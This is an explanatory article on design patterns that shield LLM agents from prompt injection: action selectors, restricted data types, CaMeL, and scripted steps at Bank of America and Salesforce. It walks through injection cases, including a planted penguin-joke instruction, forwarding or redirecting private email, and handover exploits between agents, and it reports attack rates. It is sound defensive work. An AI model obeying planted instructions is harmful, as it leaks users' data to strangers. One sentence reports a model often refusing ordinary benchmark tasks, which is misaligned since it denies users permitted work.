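In a hypothetical example, Maya has an AI assistant that can read her email, manage her calendar and send messages. She asks it to summarise the morning's email. One newsletter has a line at the bottom instructing any AI system that reads it to end its reply with a joke about penguins, and the assistant includes one in its summary.

The joke is harmless, but a stranger has made Maya's assistant do something she did not ask for. The model received her request and the newsletter as one sequence of tokens, with nothing to reliably separate her instructions from the stranger's. An attacker could use the same weakness to make an assistant forward private messages. A strict schema for tool calls would not prevent this, because a request to forward a message can satisfy the schema.

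Training makes a model less likely to obey planted instructions, but an attacker can reword them and try again. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that such defences therefore offer no guarantee.

One proposal is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should have no way to trigger a harmful action. The protection then holds even if the text completely misleads the model.

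### Choosing an action without reading the result

The simplest design they describe is the action-selector pattern. In Maya's assistant, it would work like this:

1. **List.** The developer writes the permitted actions, such as "show the latest email from a contact", "open the calendar" and "send the out-of-office reply".
2. **Choice.** Maya types "What did Daniel send me?" The model picks the first action and fills in Daniel's name.
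3. **Execution.** Ordinary software fetches the email and displays it. The model never sees it.

If Daniel's email contains the penguin instruction, only Maya reads it.

The drawback is that the assistant can't summarise the email, answer it or use it to decide what to do next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the pattern to a customer service chatbot, which can link to a customer's last order or to the password settings. They use other designs for their example of an email and calendar assistant.

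The actions on the list also have to be safe. Maya might paste text from a website into her request without noticing that it contains an instruction, and the model might then pick the wrong action. An unwanted out-of-office reply would be a nuisance, but deleting all her messages would be much worse. Like Utah's closed list of drugs and actions, this list limits the possible harm but doesn't ensure that each choice is correct.

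Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support the pattern with reasoning and case studies rather than an experiment, so they report no measured attack rate or task completion rate to compare with a baseline. Their reasoning is strong for attacks that hide instructions in retrieved material, because the model receives none of that material. A developer would still have to measure how often the model misunderstands a request and picks the wrong action.

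### Passing on only numbers, dates and list items

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for an agent to use some information from untrusted text. A reading model sees the text but cannot act, and a separate acting model never sees it. The reading model can pass on only numbers, yes-or-no values and items from a list the developer wrote in advance.

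Suppose Maya asks for an hour with Daniel this week.

1. **Invitation.** The acting model checks Maya's calendar and has an email sent to Daniel suggesting times.
2. **Reading.** Daniel replies. The reading model converts his answer into items from a list of one-hour slots, such as "Thursday 15:00".
3. **Decision.** The acting model compares the slot with Maya's calendar, then books it or suggests another.
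4. **Details.** If Daniel names a room, the reading model stores that text separately. Software copies it into the calendar entry without showing it to the acting model.

A field that accepts only listed time slots can't carry free text, such as a joke about penguins. A planted instruction might still make the reading model choose the wrong slot or store the wrong room, but it can't make the acting model open other emails.

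Jacob and colleagues enforce the data types with the model providers' structured output features. A refusal can break the schema, so a developer has to discard any reply that doesn't match it. Passing the reply's free text to the acting model would again expose that model to attack.

The researchers built three agents, each with and without this protection. The shopping agent handled 500 requests, and the attack was a product review written to stop the agent from buying the right item. The calendar agent arranged meetings between 100 pairs of simulated people, and the attack was a request for private calendar entries. The software repair agent worked from 180 real bug reports, and the attack was an instruction to create an unrelated file.

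| Agent | Successful attacks, unprotected | Successful attacks, protected | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The completion rates are for runs without an attack. The zeros confirm that the software worked as designed.

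The unprotected rates are less informative. Each test used one fixed attack text, and a determined attacker would try many. The bug-fixing rate may exaggerate GPT-5.2's weakness, because a request for an extra file can look like a normal part of a bug report.

The protection did not measurably reduce performance when the agent needed only a few numbers or time slots. However, the bug-fixing agent's successful repairs fell from about 123 to 81. Its acting model received data such as the type of bug, the likely files and the line numbers, but not the bug report. It also received a repair plan, which a judge had chosen from three candidates written by another model without access to the report. The unprotected agent had no such help, so the data types alone might have reduced the number of repairs even further.

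This design rules out tasks that depend on details nobody can list in advance, such as answering a complaint or following a colleague's written directions. The developer also has to work out which fields a task needs. Jacob and colleagues report that this took considerable testing for the bug-fixing agent.

### When a permitted value is false

Suppose someone other than Daniel joins the email thread and falsely writes that Daniel now prefers Friday at 15:00. The reading model returns "Friday 15:00", which is on the list, and the assistant books it. Maya shows up on Friday, but Daniel doesn't. The booking is wrong even though it is valid and no instruction reached the acting model.

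Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent this kind of deception, which they consider arguably distinct from prompt injection. The distinction is reasonable, since a human secretary could have fallen for the same email. But restricting the data type only controls what kind of value reaches the assistant, which still has to decide whether to believe it.

The harm from a false value depends on what the value controls. A false time slot wastes an hour, but if the assistant pays invoices, a false amount could cost thousands of pounds. Checking the value against a second source can help. The assistant could compare an invoice with the original order, or accept a new meeting time only from Daniel's address.

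Combining several sources offers partial protection. The shopping agent's reading model scored each review from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supported the product, and the acting model received the median score. One dishonest review among many would barely move the median, but a seller who posted enough dishonest reviews could change it.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, lets free text pass through an agent but keeps it from the model that plans the work. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the design works. If Maya writes, "Send Thursday's agenda to the address in Daniel's last email," the planning model does not see the text of Daniel's email.

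1. **Plan.** A planning model sees her request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches Daniel's email, extracts the address and sends the agenda there.
2. **Reading.** A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. **Labels.** The software that runs the program stores the address with a record of its source and of who may read it. Any value derived from the address carries the record forward.
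4. **Check.** Before the agenda goes out, a rule written by the developer examines the request and its labels, then allows or blocks it. The rule might permit the agenda to go only to people who already have access to it.

An instruction to tell a penguin joke can't add a step to the program. A more deceptive email could still make the reading model return a stranger's address, and the program would then send the agenda there. The fixed plan does not prevent this, but the rule in step 4 can. CaMeL therefore needs both the plan, to protect the choice of actions, and the rule, to control where information goes.

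A plan may contain alternatives, such as booking a room if Daniel accepts and suggesting Friday if he declines. A false email can determine which of these happens, but it can't add a third option. The labels record where a value came from but don't verify it, so if the email gives the wrong room number, that number still goes into the calendar.

Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any step runs. A developer could use it to reject every plan that sends a message to an address from an untrusted source. Checking first avoids stopping a task halfway, after some actions have taken effect. The check covers paths that a real run might never take, so it can reject safe plans.

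The three designs would handle Maya's requests differently:

| Maya's request | Action-selector | Restricted data types | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Show me Daniel's latest email" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Book a time that Daniel suggests" | No | Yes | Yes, if the plan covers his possible replies |
| "Send the agenda to the address he gives" | No | Only by copying the address unseen | Yes, if the rules allow that recipient |
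| "Do whatever Daniel's email asks" | No | Only for requests on a prepared list | Only for requests the plan foresaw |

The last request is a natural one to make of an assistant, but it means the contents of Daniel's email determine what the assistant does next. A system that carried it out without limits would be open to prompt injection by design.

### Tests of CaMeL

AgentDojo is a common test for these defences. It gives agents tasks in simulated email, banking, messaging and travel systems, with attacks planted in the data they read. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completed a comparable share of the tasks.

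Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested the design again on newer models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). One of the colleagues, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original design. The team divided AgentDojo's 97 tasks among several cooperating agents and ran each model on 949 combinations of a task and an attack. They set no rules for step 4, so the results show the effect of the fixed plan alone.

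| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On average, CaMeL cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.9% to 0.2%, a reduction of about 98%. A model can have a low rate without CaMeL even if it does not resist attacks well. Flash Lite completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out some of the attackers' requests. Fable 5 frequently refused ordinary tasks in this benchmark, which also makes it hard to misuse.

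The attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. In Maya's case, one agent might read Daniel's email and paste part of it into its instructions to a second agent that sends messages. The second agent treats everything in those instructions as coming from its user, so it gives Daniel's text the same authority as the user's own instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing such text through a separate channel that the second agent's planning model cannot read, and no attack then succeeded against any of the five models.

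CaMeL reduced how many ordinary tasks the models completed. In the divided version of AgentDojo, the five models completed an average of 71.7% of tasks without CaMeL and substantially fewer with it. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the average completion rate by 21.6 percentage points compared with the unprotected systems. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channel lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two.

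Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any data. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent can't add a step when it gets an unexpected reply. In some maintenance tasks, an agent that could not find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for similar ones, and the plan continued unchanged. Maya's assistant could make the same mistake by sending next Thursday's agenda when this week's was missing.

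CaMeL did less well in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026). Newly generated attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which filters suspicious text out of the input, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases. If so, one attack succeeded against CaMeL and three against PromptArmor.

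*INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-based control on five models, using 200 attack-task combinations for each. The control did not clearly reduce successful attacks. The researchers limit this finding to their own adaptation, which worked at the command-shell level, so it doesn't refute the original design. It is still a warning to buyers, because a product can be "CaMeL-style" without keeping untrusted text away from the planner.

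Peters-Gill and colleagues note that even the original software can miss indirect influences, so a value determined by something in an untrusted email may keep a trusted label.

### What the limits add to a current model

The better a model resists planted instructions on its own, the less protection a restriction can add. In 2026, attack rates varied more between settings than between the leading models.

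VentureBeat reports test results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Later models seem to resist prompt injection better. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through the chat, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. The latter matter for an email assistant because strangers can write to it.

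In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, CaMeL gave GPT-5.5 no measurable protection, because no attack succeeded even without it. It would also have left users with unfinished tasks. The researchers warn against concluding that the model is immune, since attackers in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model tested. In *The Devil is in the Context*, a recent base model withstood all the existing attacks selected for the test but failed against 17.5% of the new ones, which shows how much the results depend on the choice of attacks.

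Low success rates can also matter because attackers can repeat an attack with little effort. If Fable 5's rate of 1.5% applied in real use, someone who emailed 10,000 assistants would succeed with about 150. A restriction that completely blocks an action keeps blocking it no matter how many times an attacker tries.

A strong model with ordinary safeguards may be enough for an assistant that only summarises newsletters, since the worst outcome is a misleading summary. A hard limit is much easier to justify when an agent handles private data, reads messages from strangers and can send information out. Judging by the Opus 4.6 figures, agents that operate a screen may need protection most, but they are also difficult to restrict in this way because they usually have to look at each page before choosing the next click, which conflicts with a plan made in advance.

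### Erica at Bank of America

Bank of America's customer assistant, Erica, is one of the largest systems that work from a fixed list. American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people* explains that Erica matches each request to an "intent", the bank's term for a curated answer or workflow. If a customer types that they want to send Jorge $20 for last week's lunch, Erica classifies the request as a payment, finds Jorge in the contact list, fills in the amount and a note, and prompts the customer to confirm.

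This resembles the action-selector pattern with a person's approval added. A customer can't get Erica to take an action that the bank never built. Erica could still select the wrong Jorge, and the customer would have to notice the mistake before confirming.

The bank avoids large language models in this role partly because of concerns about accuracy. Nikki Katz, its head of digital, told American Banker that "precision and accuracy matter a lot less" when she asks ChatGPT about football programmes for her child.

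In American Banker's *'The data has to be perfect'*, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, says that 20 million customers use Erica 200 million times a quarter and that it can answer 700 types of question. Bank of America (2025) reports more than 75,000 updates to Erica since launch, so a closed list of 700 question types takes constant work.

None of those figures measures errors. The closest is the bank's claim that more than 98% of users find the information they need. The bank does not explain in the announcement how it measured this, and it might have counted customers who received a wrong balance or misunderstood a fee as satisfied. Even if the claim is accurate, up to 400,000 of 20 million customers would not have found what they needed. The bank also has an interest in the result, because it promotes Erica as a reason to bank there and credits it with reducing calls to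 its staff.

Bank of America has since added generative AI to EricaAssist, a related tool for employees. Bank of America (2026) says that more than 18,000 employees use it, and that it offers guidance in under three seconds and shortens calls by nearly a minute. These figures do not measure whether the guidance is correct, but employees can correct it before passing it on to customers.

### Scripted steps at Salesforce

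Salesforce, which sells business software, gave its AI agents more freedom at first and then added restrictions. Its product Agentforce lets companies build agents for work such as customer service. In December 2025, Wallstreetcn (2025) summarised a report by The Information that Salesforce executives trusted large language models less than they had a year earlier. Models began to omit instructions when given more than eight, and agents strayed from their task when users asked unrelated questions.

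Salesforce also reports that its agents kept no record of which required steps a user had finished, so they sometimes returned to a completed step, and developers could not enforce the order of steps. The newer version, generally available since February 2026, lets developers write fixed steps in a language called Agent Script and leave other decisions to the model.

For a refund, for example, the script could require the agent to confirm the customer's identity, find the order and check the return period, in that order. The model would still interpret the customer's messages and write the replies. Kharrat, a product director at Salesforce, describes six levels of control, from a model that chooses actions without instructions to one that works within a script. A company can therefore use strict steps for refunds and a looser design for questions about opening hours.

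One Salesforce executive told Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products, that "90% consistency is not okay" in financial services or healthcare. If an agent follows each of five steps 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it completes all five correctly only about 90% of the time. Ordinary code that runs the steps in order removes this source of error.

*What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy* rejects some commentators' view that the change was an admission that language models had failed. The new design still depends on a language model, so "retreat" overstates the change. But Salesforce did move decisions from the model to fixed code after seeing the model make mistakes.

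The evidence that scripted controls reduced errors is an anecdote from the seller, Salesforce, which says they fixed one of its own quiz agents. In *Agent Script*, a product page, Salesforce promises to "guarantee consistency" and to make critical workflows follow the same steps every time. Code can guarantee the order of the steps, but not that the model understood the customer or that the company wrote the right steps, and a faulty script would repeat the same mistake with every customer.

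Salesforce also presents scripting mainly as a way to make agents reliable, and its reliability claims are not evidence about prompt injection. A script can stop planted text from making the agent skip the identity check. But if the model then reads a customer's message and chooses the refund amount, the text can still influence that choice. To measure that influence, Salesforce or its customers would have to run the same attacks on an agent with and without the script and count wrong actions as well as skipped steps.
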